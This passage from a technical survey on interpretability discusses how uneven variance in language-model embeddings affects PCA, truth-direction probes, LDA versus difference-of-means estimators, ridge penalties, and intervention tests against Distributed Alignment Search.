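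The two versions of BLOOM-560M differ in fewer ways. After instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow written requests, the number of components needed for 98% of the variance fell from 20 to 2, and the clustering score rose from 0.21 to 0.84. ILO rose too, but only from 0.25 to 0.37. Sharing therefore probably increased, but the clustering score exaggerates the increase.

### Truth and training order

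The share of variance along a concept direction can differ widely within one layer of one model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones in nine data sets, using the final token's vector at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then measured the share of variance along each probe's direction and along the highest-variance direction at right angles to it. The table shows results for seven of the data sets.

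| What the statement requires | Share along truth direction | Largest share at right angles |
|---|---|---|
| One fact about a city's country | 17.0% | 29.3% |
| One negated fact | 13.6% | 8.5% |
| Two facts joined by "and" | 29.3% | 18.5% |
| Counting among two cities | 3.3% | 11.6% |
| Counting among five cities | 1.1% | 42.6% |
| One arithmetic operation | 1.0% | 32.6% |
| Three arithmetic operations | 0.5% | 28.2% |

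An average direction in this 4,096-dimensional space accounts for 0.024% of the variance, so even the lowest of these shares is about 20 times the average. For negated facts and pairs of facts, the truth direction accounts for more variance than any direction orthogonal to it, and a plot of the leading components would probably show true and false statements as separate clusters. For one-step arithmetic, the truth direction accounts for only 1% of the variance, while another direction accounts for 33%. The probe still separates correct from incorrect sums well on new examples, but a plot of PC1 could easily fail to show the difference.

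The low shares for the hardest tasks are more difficult to interpret. On counting among five cities, the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one only 82% of the time. Its direction may hold little variance either because truth has a weak linear representation there or because the probe has not found the best direction. The high shares would probably be much lower in ordinary text. The factual data sets consist of near-identical sentences about cities, which removes most other sources of variance, and half of the sentences are true, which maximises p(1 − p).

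Poulis and colleagues plotted each data set with the truth direction as the horizontal axis and the highest-variance direction orthogonal to it as the vertical axis. Unlike a PCA plot, this always shows a concept that the probe has found, but it can also show one that isn't there. With 4,096 dimensions and about 1,100 training statements, some direction will separate the training points under almost any labelling, so the plot is informative only for statements that were not used to train the probe.

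A concept can also be absent from the leading components when none of them dominates. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six data sets in sequence, each about different people whose names had been replaced with random strings. Probes could then distinguish people in the first data set from people in the last about 90% of the time, including people the probes had not been trained on. In a version with two data sets, the top principal components explained less than 10% of the variance and showed no separation between the earlier and later data sets.

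Principal component analysis revealed the order of training when Krasheninnikov and colleagues applied it to the mean activation of each of the six data sets. The first two components held 72% and 10% of the variance among the means, which lay along a slightly curved line in training order. The same plane held only 1.13% of the variance of the individual activations. Averaging helped because each data set covered roughly 2,700 people. The mean of that many independent vectors has about 1/2,700 of their variance, while the differences between data sets remain.

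That 1.13% is still more than ten times the variance that two average directions would hold in a 2,048-dimensional space. The signal lies outside the leading components, but it isn't at the bottom of the spectrum. A direction can have too little variance to be useful in a PCA plot but enough for a probe to use easily.

### Where concepts fall in the spectrum of the output embeddings

Some claims about "low-variance" concept directions refer to a different covariance matrix. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, used the output embeddings instead of the activations. For the output embeddings eᵢ of n tokens in one language, they computed

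M = (e₁e₁ᵀ + … + eₙeₙᵀ) / n

plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. Adding a vector v to the final hidden state changes token i's logit by eᵢ·v, so vᵀMv is the average squared change in the logits. A direction low in this spectrum is one that has little effect on the next-token scores. The spectrum does not show how much the activations vary along it. M is also not centred, so a common offset can look like a high-variance direction, even though it has no effect on the predictions.

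Acharya and colleagues computed these spectra for 17 models while testing whether whitening helps to transfer concepts between languages. For each of 27 concepts, such as male–female, country–capital and verb endings, they ran pairs of words through a model and averaged the differences between final-layer activations to get a concept direction. They then counted how many eigenvectors of M, starting from the largest eigenvalue, were needed to capture half of the direction's squared length. On average, these eigenvectors accounted for 92.6% of the variance, compared with 75.8% for random directions. Concept directions therefore lay further toward the low-variance end of the spectrum than random directions did.

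The results behind this average differ widely between models. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the halfway point came at 99.7% for concepts and 71.1% for random directions. In Llama-3.2-3B, both figures were 77.1%. In Llama-3.2-1B, the concepts lay slightly higher in the spectrum than random directions. In OLMoE-1B-7B they lay much higher, with the halfway point at 62.0% for concepts and 73.6% for random directions.

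Subtraction could produce part of the effect. If two paired words have activations s + c and s − c, their difference is 2c, and the shared part s cancels. The words in a pair are similar by design, so their activations probably have similar values along many of the directions that vary most across the vocabulary. The difference of means then has only a small component along those directions, even if they also carry information about the concept.

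To check for this, Acharya and colleagues repeated the analysis with the weights of linear probes and with features from sparse autoencoders, neither of which requires subtracting paired activations. The results supported the same conclusion, but some barely differed from chance. They gave each direction a score that is negative when the direction lies mostly in the low-variance part. A negative score is weak evidence by itself, because random directions get one too. In Qwen2.5-3B, probe directions scored −0.185 and random directions scored −0.175.

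The output embeddings showed the reverse pattern. When Acharya and colleagues subtracted the output embeddings of paired words instead of their activations, the resulting directions lay towards the high-variance end in all four models tested, while differences between random tokens lay towards the low-variance end. They suggest that transformers rotate concepts out of high-variance directions during processing. This remains a hypothesis without measurements at each layer. The two kinds of vector also need not match, because an output embedding has to change the score of a specific word, whereas an activation can contain information that later steps use in other ways.

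### When high-variance directions carry the information

Dominant coordinates can contain the information a researcher is looking for, particularly in fine-tuned models, so removing them as noise can discard it. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, found that outlier coordinates from pretraining persist when a model is fine-tuned for classification. The value of a single outlier coordinate was then enough to perform some tasks with little loss of accuracy.

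The variance formula suggests why fine-tuning can have this effect. Training a classifier pushes the classes apart, which increases D, and the gap between them may become the largest source of variance in the final layers. The gap contributes more variance when the classes are balanced. The formula doesn't explain why the gap should appear in coordinates that were already outliers. Training may reuse these coordinates because later weights are already sensitive to them, which would make it easy to change the output.

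Parts of speech also tend to be slightly easier to predict from high-variance directions, at least in the spectrum of the output embeddings. Acharya and colleagues trained probes to identify them from English activations, using only the top 10% or only the bottom 10% of the eigenvectors of M. Probes using the top 10% were more accurate in six of eight models, by 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, accuracy was 62.8% with the top directions and 57.6% with the bottom ones. In the other two models, both Qwen2.5, probes using the bottom 10% were more accurate.

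These gaps are small next to the accuracy of the full vectors, which was 78% to 86%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the bottom 10% of directions did better than a random set of the same size (62.5% compared with 60.2%). On Chinese text, the bottom directions did better than the top ones in both models tested, including one where the top directions had done better on English. Grammatical information is therefore spread across the whole spectrum, with somewhat more at one end or the other depending on the model and the language. The paper's title, which contrasts concepts that whisper with syntax that shouts, overstates these results.

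An intervention experiment gives firmer evidence that the high-variance directions matter for the model's predictions. Acharya and colleagues split each concept direction into parts and added each part to the activations separately. In Gemma-2-2B, adding the part in the top 10% of eigenvectors raised perplexity by 4.8%, compared with 1.8% for the part in the bottom 10%. The two Llama models showed a similar pattern, but Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B did not. A larger effect from the top part is unsurprising, since the eigenvalues of M measure how strongly a direction affects the logits.

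### Contrast pairs without labels

Some methods try to make the leading component meaningful by removing other sources of variance first. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a truth direction without knowing which answers were correct. One of their methods works as follows:

1. Write each question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and record an activation for each version.
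2. Subtract the average "yes" activation from all the "yes" activations, and the average "no" activation from all the "no" activations. This removes the constant effect of the answer word.
3. Subtract each question's "no" activation from its "yes" activation.
4. Take PC1 of these differences as the truth direction.

The topic and wording of a question affect both its "yes" and "no" versions, so much of their influence cancels when one version's embedding is subtracted from the other's. Correctness doesn't cancel, because if "yes" is right then "no" is wrong. The method works if correctness is the largest source of variance left among the differences.

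Other properties survive the subtraction if they affect the "yes" and "no" versions differently. Suppose each difference is a·t·u + b·s·v, where u and v are perpendicular unit vectors, t is +1 if "yes" is correct and −1 if it isn't, and s is +1 or −1 depending on an unrelated property of the question. If t and s are balanced and independent, the variance is a² along u and b² along v. With a = 1 and b = 2, PC1 is v, which accounts for 80% of the variance. Classifying questions by the sign of the projection onto v gives the right answer only half the time, but nothing in the unlabelled data shows that v is the wrong direction.

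Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) produced this failure deliberately in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*. They added one of two irrelevant words, chosen at random, to each prompt, and in another experiment they added a fictional character's opinion. Label-free methods, including the one based on PC1, often sorted the prompts by the added word or opinion instead of by the correct answer. The researchers interpret this as evidence that such methods find the most prominent feature, which need not represent the model's knowledge.

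They also proved that a related method has the same weakness. That method trains a probe to give the two versions of a question probabilities that add up to 1 and are close to 0 or 1. For any yes-or-no property h of a question, a probe that outputs h for the "yes" version and 1 − h for the "no" version meets both requirements perfectly, so the training objective can't single out truth. A linear probe can only use properties that the activations encode linearly, but many properties besides truth are encoded that way.

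Differences between prompts can have a dominant component even when researchers know the labels. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied six properties of how a prompt frames a task, such as whether it mentions that someone will score the answer or that mistakes would be dangerous. For each property, they wrote 200 pairs of prompts that asked the same question with opposite framings and computed the mean difference in activations. Across five models, PC1 of the six mean differences explained 68% to 97% of their variance. Li, Bai and colleagues interpret PC1 as a shared signal that the prompt has been modified.

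If they are right, six differences of means that appear to represent six concepts mostly represent one, but the percentage doesn't establish this. Six perpendicular vectors share no direction, yet if one has length 5 and the others have length 1, the longest accounts for 25/30 = 83% of their total squared length. The proposed signal is also hard to reconcile with the design, because both prompts in a pair contain a framing sentence, so a general response to added text should largely cancel. The cosines between the six differences, which don't depend on their lengths, would show whether they share a direction.

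Li and colleagues found that the weights of probes trained on the same contrasts were nearly perpendicular, with an average absolute cosine below 0.06, and concluded that the six properties are independent. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because low cosines are normal in the 5,120-dimensional space of Qwen3-14B, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.014. Li and colleagues also took each probe from the layer where it was most accurate, so some of the cosines compare directions from different layers.

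### Checking a leading component

A few quick checks can show what a leading component represents. The first is to examine the tokens with the most extreme projections onto it. If they are mostly first tokens or punctuation marks, the component probably reflects massive activations, and the analysis should be repeated without those tokens. Comparing a classifier trained on the k leading components with one trained on k random directions shows whether the leading components are especially informative, and comparing it with one trained on the full vectors shows how much they miss.

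For contrast pairs, researchers can test whether the projections onto PC1 correlate with each property that varies between pairs, including prompt length, answer order and wording. A strong correlation suggests that PC1 is an artefact of the prompts. A few dozen labelled examples are also enough to detect a PC1 that is unrelated to the concept, but they can't distinguish a PC1 that represents the concept from one that represents something that usually accompanies it.

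## Training a linear probe on unevenly spread embeddings

With unlimited data and no penalty on its weights, a linear probe is unaffected by how the variance is spread. If we replace every embedding x with Ax, where A is any invertible matrix, the weights (A⁻¹)ᵀw give the same scores that w gave before, so the best achievable accuracy doesn't change. In practice, probes are trained on limited data, usually with a weight penalty, and for a finite number of steps. Each of these makes the result depend on scale, so some failures that look like missing information are caused by the fitting procedure.

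### Fifty examples per class

The difference of means is the estimator most sensitive to noise in high-variance directions. With 50 examples per class from the toy data, the true difference on the loud axis is zero, but each class average has a sampling variance of 100/50 = 2, so their difference has a standard deviation of √(2 + 2) = 2. The true difference on the concept axis is also 2, so a sampling error of one standard deviation turns the estimated direction 45 degrees away from the concept.

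Along that direction, the score is the sum of the loud and concept values, so the class means lie at +1 and −1 while the standard deviation within each class is about 10. Even the best threshold classifies only 54% of examples correctly. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so reaching 90% accuracy would typically take about 14,000 examples per class.

Dividing each difference by the variance within the classes fixes the problem.

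| Axis | Typical estimated difference | Within-class variance | Weight after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loud | 2 (sampling error) | 100 | 0.02 |
| Concept | 2 (real) | 0.25 | 8 |
| Near-silent | 0.002 (sampling error) | 0.0001 | 20 |

These weights classify 97.7% of new examples correctly, which matches the best possible accuracy to one decimal place. The largest weight falls on the near-silent axis, where embeddings vary so little that it hardly changes the score. But the weight vector points 68 degrees away from the concept axis, so an accurate probe's direction can be a poor choice for interventions.

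When the axes are correlated, the same correction uses the full within-class covariance matrix Σ_W, computed after subtracting each class's own mean:

w = Σ_W⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) maximises the variance of a linear probe's scores between classes relative to their variance within classes. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, no other classifier is more accurate.

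The formula also shows why the size of a concept's signal is a poor guide to how easily a probe can read it. A gap of 2 between the class means allows 54% accuracy along the high-variance axis, 97.7% along the concept axis and practically 100% along the axis with almost no variance. *Convergent Evolution* (2026), a study of how language models represent numbers, shows more generally that when two sets of embeddings carry periodic signals of identical strength, their LDA separation of T classes can still differ by a factor of up to T − 1 times the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the within-class scatter.

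### When to apply the correction

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark used both estimators to find truth directions in Llama-2 models. They call the difference of means a mass-mean probe, and their corrected version is LDA. They applied the correction only when the training and test statements came from the same data set.

Suppose statements vary both in truth and in how closely their words are associated, and the directions for these two features are not perpendicular. Projecting onto the truth direction then picks up some association as noise. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) tilts the probe's weights to cancel this noise, which helps as long as association varies in the same way in new data. If the new data have a different covariance, the tilt may remove too much or too little.

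On data sets not used for training, the uncorrected version was on average about as accurate as logistic regression in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, but less accurate in the 7-billion-parameter model. It probably benefited from narrow data sets, which contain little unrelated variation to cause sampling error.

More varied text shows a larger gap between the estimators. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a family of directions that runs from LDA to the difference of means:

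w = (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

As λ grows, the λI term outweighs the covariance and the direction of w approaches the difference of means. One experiment tested 13 values of λ on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, using answers to trivia-like questions labelled true or false and restaurant and shop reviews labelled positive or negative. It used the last token's vector from a layer a little before the middle of the network, and scored each direction by AUROC, the probability that a random example with the concept scores above a random example without it. On held-out texts, the difference of means scored between 0.60 and 0.89. The best directions scored 0.96 to 0.98, with λ close to the average within-class variance per dimension.

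Some λ is necessary here because Σ_W must be estimated from limited data. With 50 examples per class, the estimate has at most 98 nonzero eigenvalues, so it has no inverse in a 4,096-dimensional space. Even knowing the true covariance would not solve the problem, because LDA gives the noise in every direction equal weight, and small errors in 4,095 directions add up. If the concept separates the classes as well as it does in the toy data and the other 4,095 directions are irrelevant, LDA with the true covariance and 50 examples per class reaches only about 72% accuracy.

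Setting λ to the average within-class variance is a good starting point but can fail when one direction dominates that average. In the toy data the average is 33.4, nearly all of it from the loud axis. With this λ and a typical sampling error, accuracy is 65%. Setting λ to 0.25, the within-class variance of the concept axis, restores it to 97.7%. The average may have worked well for Sadeghi and Becker partly because they used last-token vectors, which leave out the first position, where massive activations often occur.

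### What a weight penalty does to quiet concepts

An L2 (ridge) penalty adds λ times the squared length of the weight vector to the loss. Reading a low-variance concept therefore incurs a larger penalty, because the probe needs larger weights. If an axis shrinks by a factor of 10, the probe needs a weight 10 times larger to produce the same score, and the penalty on that weight is 100 times larger.

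For ridge regression, Emneby and colleagues give the weight along each principal component:

w = c / (s² + λ/n)

Here c is the sample covariance between the target and the position along the component, s² is the variance along the component, and n is the number of examples. Without a penalty, sampling error gives a component unrelated to the target a weight of roughly σ/(s√n), where σ is the standard deviation of the target. This grows without limit as s shrinks, which explains the weight of 20 on the axis with almost no variance. With a penalty, the divisor can't fall below λ/n, so weights on the components with the least variance go to zero.

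When the penalty is so strong that λ/n is much larger than every s², the weights become proportional to c, which is the difference of means for a target with two classes. Ridge regression on two-class labels gives the same family of directions that Sadeghi and Becker tested, with λ/n in place of their λ. Strengthening the penalty therefore moves the probe from LDA towards the difference of means, which reached 54% on the toy data.

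The next table shows this for 50 examples per class and sampling errors of typical size. In the last column, every axis is divided by its standard deviation before fitting.

| λ/n | Accuracy, original axes | Accuracy, standardized axes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 1 | 97.4% | 97.5% |
| 10 | 82.8% | 97.1% |
| 100 | 57.9% | 97.0% |
| Very large | 54.0% | 97.0% |

Standardizing divides each coordinate k by its standard deviation s_k, so its weight must be multiplied by s_k to keep the probe's score the same. In terms of the original weights, the penalty becomes λ times the sum of s_k²w_k². If the coordinates are uncorrelated, this sum is the variance of the probe's score. The penalty therefore no longer favors high-variance coordinates over low-variance ones.

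Standardizing can do harm when a data set contains many useless axes with low variance. Suppose the toy data had 4,093 more useless axes with almost no variance. Standardizing would raise the variance of each to 1, and the strongly penalised probe in the bottom row would drop from 97% to about 55%. A probe on the original axes with λ/n = 1 would stay near 97%, because the low-variance axes would contribute almost nothing. Whether to standardize therefore depends on whether the useless axes mostly have more or less variance than the concept, which a researcher rarely knows in advance.

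The penalty can greatly affect a probe's accuracy. Many software packages set it through C, the inverse of the penalty's strength, so a small C means a heavy penalty. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained logistic probes on 64,000 examples with 11 classes. Setting C to 1/64,000 lowered accuracy at one layer from 97.8% to 41.8%. A reader who saw only the lower figure might conclude that the layer represents the property weakly.

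Other findings hold under any reasonable penalty. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found that probe accuracy in TabPFNv2, a transformer that makes predictions from tables, jumps between layers 8 and 9. The researchers refitted the probes with five values of C from 0.01 to 100, on 45 data sets with five random seeds each, and the jump stayed between 0.29 and 0.32. This is good evidence that the jump comes from the representation rather than the choice of penalty.

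Comparing penalties requires held-out data. The unpenalised birth-year probe that Emneby and colleagues trained on Llama-2-7B had a squared error of 0.067, compared with 0.251 for a ridge probe, on a target with variance 1. Both figures come from the 8,000 training examples, and the probe had 4,096 weights. For an ordinary regression of that size, with normally distributed inputs and independent errors, a training error of 0.067 corresponds to about 0.28 on new examples, so the unpenalised probe's apparent advantage is probably mostly overfitting.

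### Slow optimisation

A probe fitted by gradient descent learns faster along directions in which the embeddings vary more. For squared error, each step multiplies the remaining error along principal component k by 1 − ηλ_k, where η is the step size and λ_k is the component's variance. The step size must be below 2/λ₁, or the weights along the first component diverge. With η = 1/λ₁, the number of steps needed to reduce the error along component k by a given factor is roughly proportional to λ₁/λ_k.

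On the centred toy data, this ratio is 100/1.25 = 80 for the concept axis, and reducing the error along that axis to 1% takes 366 steps. The same reduction on the near-silent axis would take 4.6 million steps. Training is slower on uncentred data because the loud axis then has an average squared value of 30² + 10² = 1,000 instead of 100. The step size has to be ten times smaller, so the concept axis needs about 3,700 steps. A common offset can therefore slow a probe's training even though it carries no information and doesn't affect the spectrum.

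Stopping training early acts much like a ridge penalty, because the weights on low-variance directions have had little time to grow. A closed-form ridge solution avoids this problem. Optimizers that estimate the curvature of the loss largely avoid it too, but they can still stop too soon on badly scaled data. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) used one such optimizer, L-BFGS, to probe a vision-language model. It describes standardization as essential because, without it, accuracy reflected the scale of the activations more than what a probe could decode. Those probes also had a fixed L2 penalty, so standardizing would have changed the effect of the penalty as well as the speed of fitting.

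### The LeJEPA lemmas

The strongest theoretical case for evenly spread embeddings comes from *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025), which introduces a method for training image encoders to spread variance evenly. The paper compares two embedding matrices, Z_aniso and Z_iso, that have the same features and total variance, but only Z_iso has equal eigenvalues. The target is y = Zβ + ε, where β holds the true weights and ε is noise with mean zero.

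The first lemma concerns bias. For any ridge penalty λ > 0, some target exists for which the probe's weights are more biased with Z_aniso than with Z_iso. The proof starts from the average error of the ridge weights:

−λ(ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹β

Balestriero and LeCun consider a true weight vector β that points along the eigenvector of ZᵀZ with the smallest eigenvalue, g_min. The penalty then removes a fraction λ/(g_min + λ) of β. If all the eigenvalues equaled their mean, g_mean, the penalty would remove λ/(g_mean + λ), which is smaller because g_mean exceeds g_min.

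The second lemma concerns variance. Without a penalty, and with independent noise of variance σ², the variances of the fitted weights add up to σ²(1/g₁ + … + 1/g_d), where g₁, …, g_d are the eigenvalues. If the eigenvalues have a fixed total, this sum is smallest when they are all equal, because 1/g is convex.

Both lemmas are correct, but they imply less about accuracy than they seem to. The first concerns the worst target. In the toy data with λ/n = 1.25, a target that depends on the concept axis loses 50% of its weight, compared with 3.6% if all three variances were equal. A target that depends on the loud axis loses only 1.2%, which is less than it would lose with equal variances. The comparison also holds λ fixed, while in practice a researcher would tune it for each set of embeddings.

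The second lemma is about errors in the weights, which need not affect predictions. A weight on a low-variance axis is very uncertain, but it multiplies values that barely vary, and the two effects cancel. The average squared error that the uncertain weights add to predictions on the training inputs is dσ²/n, regardless of the spectrum. In the toy data, the sum in the second lemma is more than 100,000 times larger than it would be with equal variances, but the prediction error is the same. The lemma matters for interpreting the weights or using them as a concept direction.

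Balestriero and LeCun extend the argument to two kinds of nonlinear probe that predict from nearby training examples. For these probes, they assume that the target is equally likely to change in any direction of embedding space. *MM-LeJEPA* (2026) shows that the conclusion depends on this assumption, since a different prior over tasks leads to a different optimal distribution. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) object to the linear result on similar grounds, arguing that natural tasks have structure and can benefit from anisotropic embeddings.

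The effect of anisotropy on a penalized probe depends mainly on whether the properties people want to predict tend to lie along high-variance directions. An encoder that gives more variance to frequently useful features makes them easier for the probe to read and makes other features harder to read. This matters for methods that treat isotropy as good in itself, such as the one in *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (Batra, Gumber and colleagues, 2026), which chooses layers to probe using a score that combines ridge error with a bonus for an even spectrum. The theoretical justification for the bonus is again a worst-case bound on errors in the weights.

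### Two probing failures

The Mamba study by Wagh and Singh appears to show anisotropy destroying a probe's input. They froze Mamba-130M and trained small classifiers on three kinds of sentence vector: the model's output at the end of each 32-token patch, the average of its outputs over all tokens, and its final recurrent state. They used RoBERTa as a reference. The classifiers had a hidden layer, so they were not strictly linear.

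In CoLA, one of the benchmarks, the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. The score is a correlation that is 0 if every answer is the same and 1 if every answer is correct. In SST-2, the task is to judge whether a film review is positive. The average cosines come from a third benchmark.

| Sentence vector | Average cosine | SST-2 accuracy | CoLA correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, patch outputs | 0.9999 | 80.5% | 0.246 |
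| Mamba, average output | 0.9966 | 84.4% | 0.253 |
| Mamba, final state | 0.9992 | 79.0% | 0.000 |
| RoBERTa, first token | 0.9985 | 82.8% | 0.265 |
| RoBERTa, average | 0.9839 | 87.7% | 0.475 |

With the final state, the CoLA classifier gave the same answer for all 1,043 validation sentences in each of three runs with different random seeds. Wagh and Singh conclude that the final states are too similar for a probe to tell apart.

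Their own controls are evidence against this explanation. The patch outputs have an even higher average cosine than the final states, yet they do about as well on CoLA as the average outputs. The final states themselves support 79% accuracy on SST-2, although that result comes from a single seed. A constant input could not reach this accuracy because the classes are roughly balanced. An average cosine of 0.9992 means that the part of each vector that differs between sentences is about 3% as long as the part they share, and the differing part is easy to recover by subtracting the mean.

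The classifiers did not subtract the common offset. They began with layer normalisation, which rescales each vector separately and so leaves the offset in place. Slow optimisation is therefore a plausible cause of the failure on CoLA. SST-2 has about eight times as many training sentences, so the same ten passes through the data gave its classifier about eight times as many steps. Another possible cause is that the final state contains little information about grammar. Standardising each coordinate over the training set and retraining would help separate the two explanations.

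Acharya and colleagues trained logistic probes with an L2 penalty on uncentred final-layer activations to recognise 27 concepts. Average accuracy was above 99% in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, but in Gemma-2-9B accuracy was 50% for 25 of the 27 concepts. The researchers suspect that the uncentred inputs interacted with the scaling in Gemma's normalisation layers, and they left the model out of their conclusions from probes.

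A linear probe with a constant term can correct for an offset, so the optimiser or the penalty is a more likely cause of the failure. With at most 228 word pairs per concept and 3,584 dimensions, a properly trained probe should at least fit its own training words. If these probes could not, their failure is not evidence about what Gemma represents.

Extreme anisotropy does not have to cause such problems. The full-vector language probes that Holmström and colleagues trained stayed accurate even in the most anisotropic layers.

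### A fitting procedure

The steps below guard against these failures. They test whether a concept can be decoded from the embeddings, but testing whether the model uses that concept requires a separate intervention.

1. Split the data into training, validation and test sets before computing anything from it. Keep related examples together, such as different answers to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), which predicts whether a model's answers are correct, groups its cross-validation by question for this reason.
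2. Compute the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate on the training set, and apply these same values to the other sets. Centring a test set on its own mean can move the decision threshold. If 90% of the toy test examples belonged to one class, it would lower accuracy from 97.7% to 69%.
3. Fit the probe on both centred and standardized vectors, since either can work better. If principal component analysis comes first, choose the number of components by validation accuracy and not by variance explained.
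4. Sweep the penalty over several powers of ten and choose the value that does best on validation data, as *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) does for its logistic probes. If the best value lies at the end of the range, extend the range. Values of λ do not carry over between models. The average within-class variance that Sadeghi and Becker measured was about 0.01 in Llama and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma.
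5. Compare a difference of means, a regularised LDA and a logistic regression. If LDA does much better than the difference of means, high-variance directions unrelated to the concept are probably distorting the latter.
6. Choose the layer and token position on validation data too. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, report accuracy at the layer that did best in validation, and give the best test-set layer only as an upper bound. The best prompt wording and token position differed between their two benchmarks.
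7. Report training accuracy and the accuracy of always guessing the most common class alongside the test result.

The quickest way to diagnose a poor result is to check training accuracy. If it is near chance even though the probe has more weights than training examples, the penalty is too strong or the optimiser has not converged. If it is near 100% but test accuracy is poor, the probe has overfitted and needs more data or a stronger penalty. The result begins to suggest that the embeddings lack a linear representation of the concept only if training has converged and validation accuracy stays near chance across a wide range of penalties.

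## Checking whether the model uses a probe's direction

A probe can predict a property accurately on new data and still point in a direction that has almost no effect on the model's output. The risk is greatest without a weight penalty, because the probe can then put nearly all its weight on directions in which the embeddings barely vary. In the intervention experiments below, the directions that change the output as intended are usually closer to the difference of means than the most accurate probe's direction is.

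### How noise takes over the weights

The formula for ridge weights in the previous section follows from fitting each principal component separately. Let zᵢⱼ be the position of example j along component i and fⱼ its target value, both centred. Ridge regression minimises

Σⱼ (Σᵢ wᵢzᵢⱼ − fⱼ)² + λ Σᵢ wᵢ²

Positions along different components are uncorrelated, so the cross terms sum to zero and the loss splits into one part per component. Setting the derivative for one component to zero gives Σⱼ zⱼ(wzⱼ − fⱼ) + λw = 0, and dividing by the number of examples n gives

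w = c / (s² + λ/n)

where, as before, c is the component's sample covariance with the target and s² its variance.

For a component unrelated to the target, c is an average of n random products and has a typical size of sσ/√n, where σ is the target's standard deviation. Dividing by s² gives the unpenalised noise weight from the previous section, σ/(s√n), which grows as s shrinks. A penalty keeps the weight below n|c|/λ, or roughly sσ√n/λ, and this bound shrinks with s.

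The next table applies the formula to 100 examples from the toy data, with labels of +1 and −1 and sampling errors of typical size.

| λ/n | Loud weight | Concept weight | Near-silent weight | Angle to the concept axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 10 | 85° |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.10 | 7° |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.001 | 1° |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 27° |
| Very large | equal to the concept weight | | almost 0 | 45° |

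The unpenalised probe is accurate even though it puts a weight of 10 on the near-silent axis. Values on that axis are around 0.01, so they change the score by about 0.1, while the concept changes it by 0.8. The angle of 85 degrees is approximate, and a full regression would typically give the near-silent axis a weight of about 4.5, for an angle of 80 degrees. The LDA weights in the previous section were 68 degrees off because that calculation ignored chance correlations between the axes.

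If two embeddings differ only on the concept axis, by 2, copying the component along the unpenalised probe's direction from one to the other moves the concept coordinate by 0.013, less than 1% of the way. With the penalised probe (λ/n = 0.01), it moves 98% of the way. Even a model that relied entirely on the concept axis would barely respond to the intervention along the unpenalised probe, so if the output barely changes, that is not evidence that the model ignores the concept.

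### Two networks with a causal reference

Emneby and colleagues tested this account in a small transformer and in Llama-2-7B. They compared the directions of unpenalised and ridge probes with those from Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find the direction along which interventions give the right output. DAS does not select directions for how well they predict the target, so it can serve as a causal reference.

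The small transformer has four layers and 64-dimensional embeddings. Shai and colleagues (2024) had trained it to predict symbols from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between three hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. The best prediction depends only on the belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far, and it can be calculated exactly for any belief state. Emneby and colleagues fitted probes for the belief state on every sequence of one to eight symbols. They then applied the smallest edit that made the probe output a chosen belief state, and compared the transformer's prediction with the best prediction for that belief state.

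For Llama-2-7B, they used the birth-year probes mentioned earlier, fitted to layer 8 at the last token of 8,000 people's names. The prompts ended in "was born in 19", so the next digit gave the decade. The intervention was an interchange between a base person with activation a and a source person with activation a′, along a direction v of length 1:

a + (vᵀa′ − vᵀa)v

The intervention loss is the mean squared difference between the decade the model then predicts and the source person's decade.

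| Network | Direction | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along it | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov | Unpenalised | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Markov | Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.10 | 28.9° |
| Markov | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.72 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Unpenalised | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.07 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
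| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.689 | 6.42 | 8.28 | 0° |

The angles for the Markov network are between planes, because three probabilities that sum to 1 have only two degrees of freedom. In both networks, the unpenalised probe has the lowest probe loss and by far the highest intervention loss. For Llama, the loss without any intervention is 13.7, which corresponds to a typical error of 3.7 decades. Intervening along the ridge probe's direction reduces this error to 2.7 decades, and using the DAS direction reduces it to 2.5. DAS gives the most control over the model's answer, but a readout from its direction alone explains only about 31% of the variance in birth year.

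### What held-out data can and cannot catch

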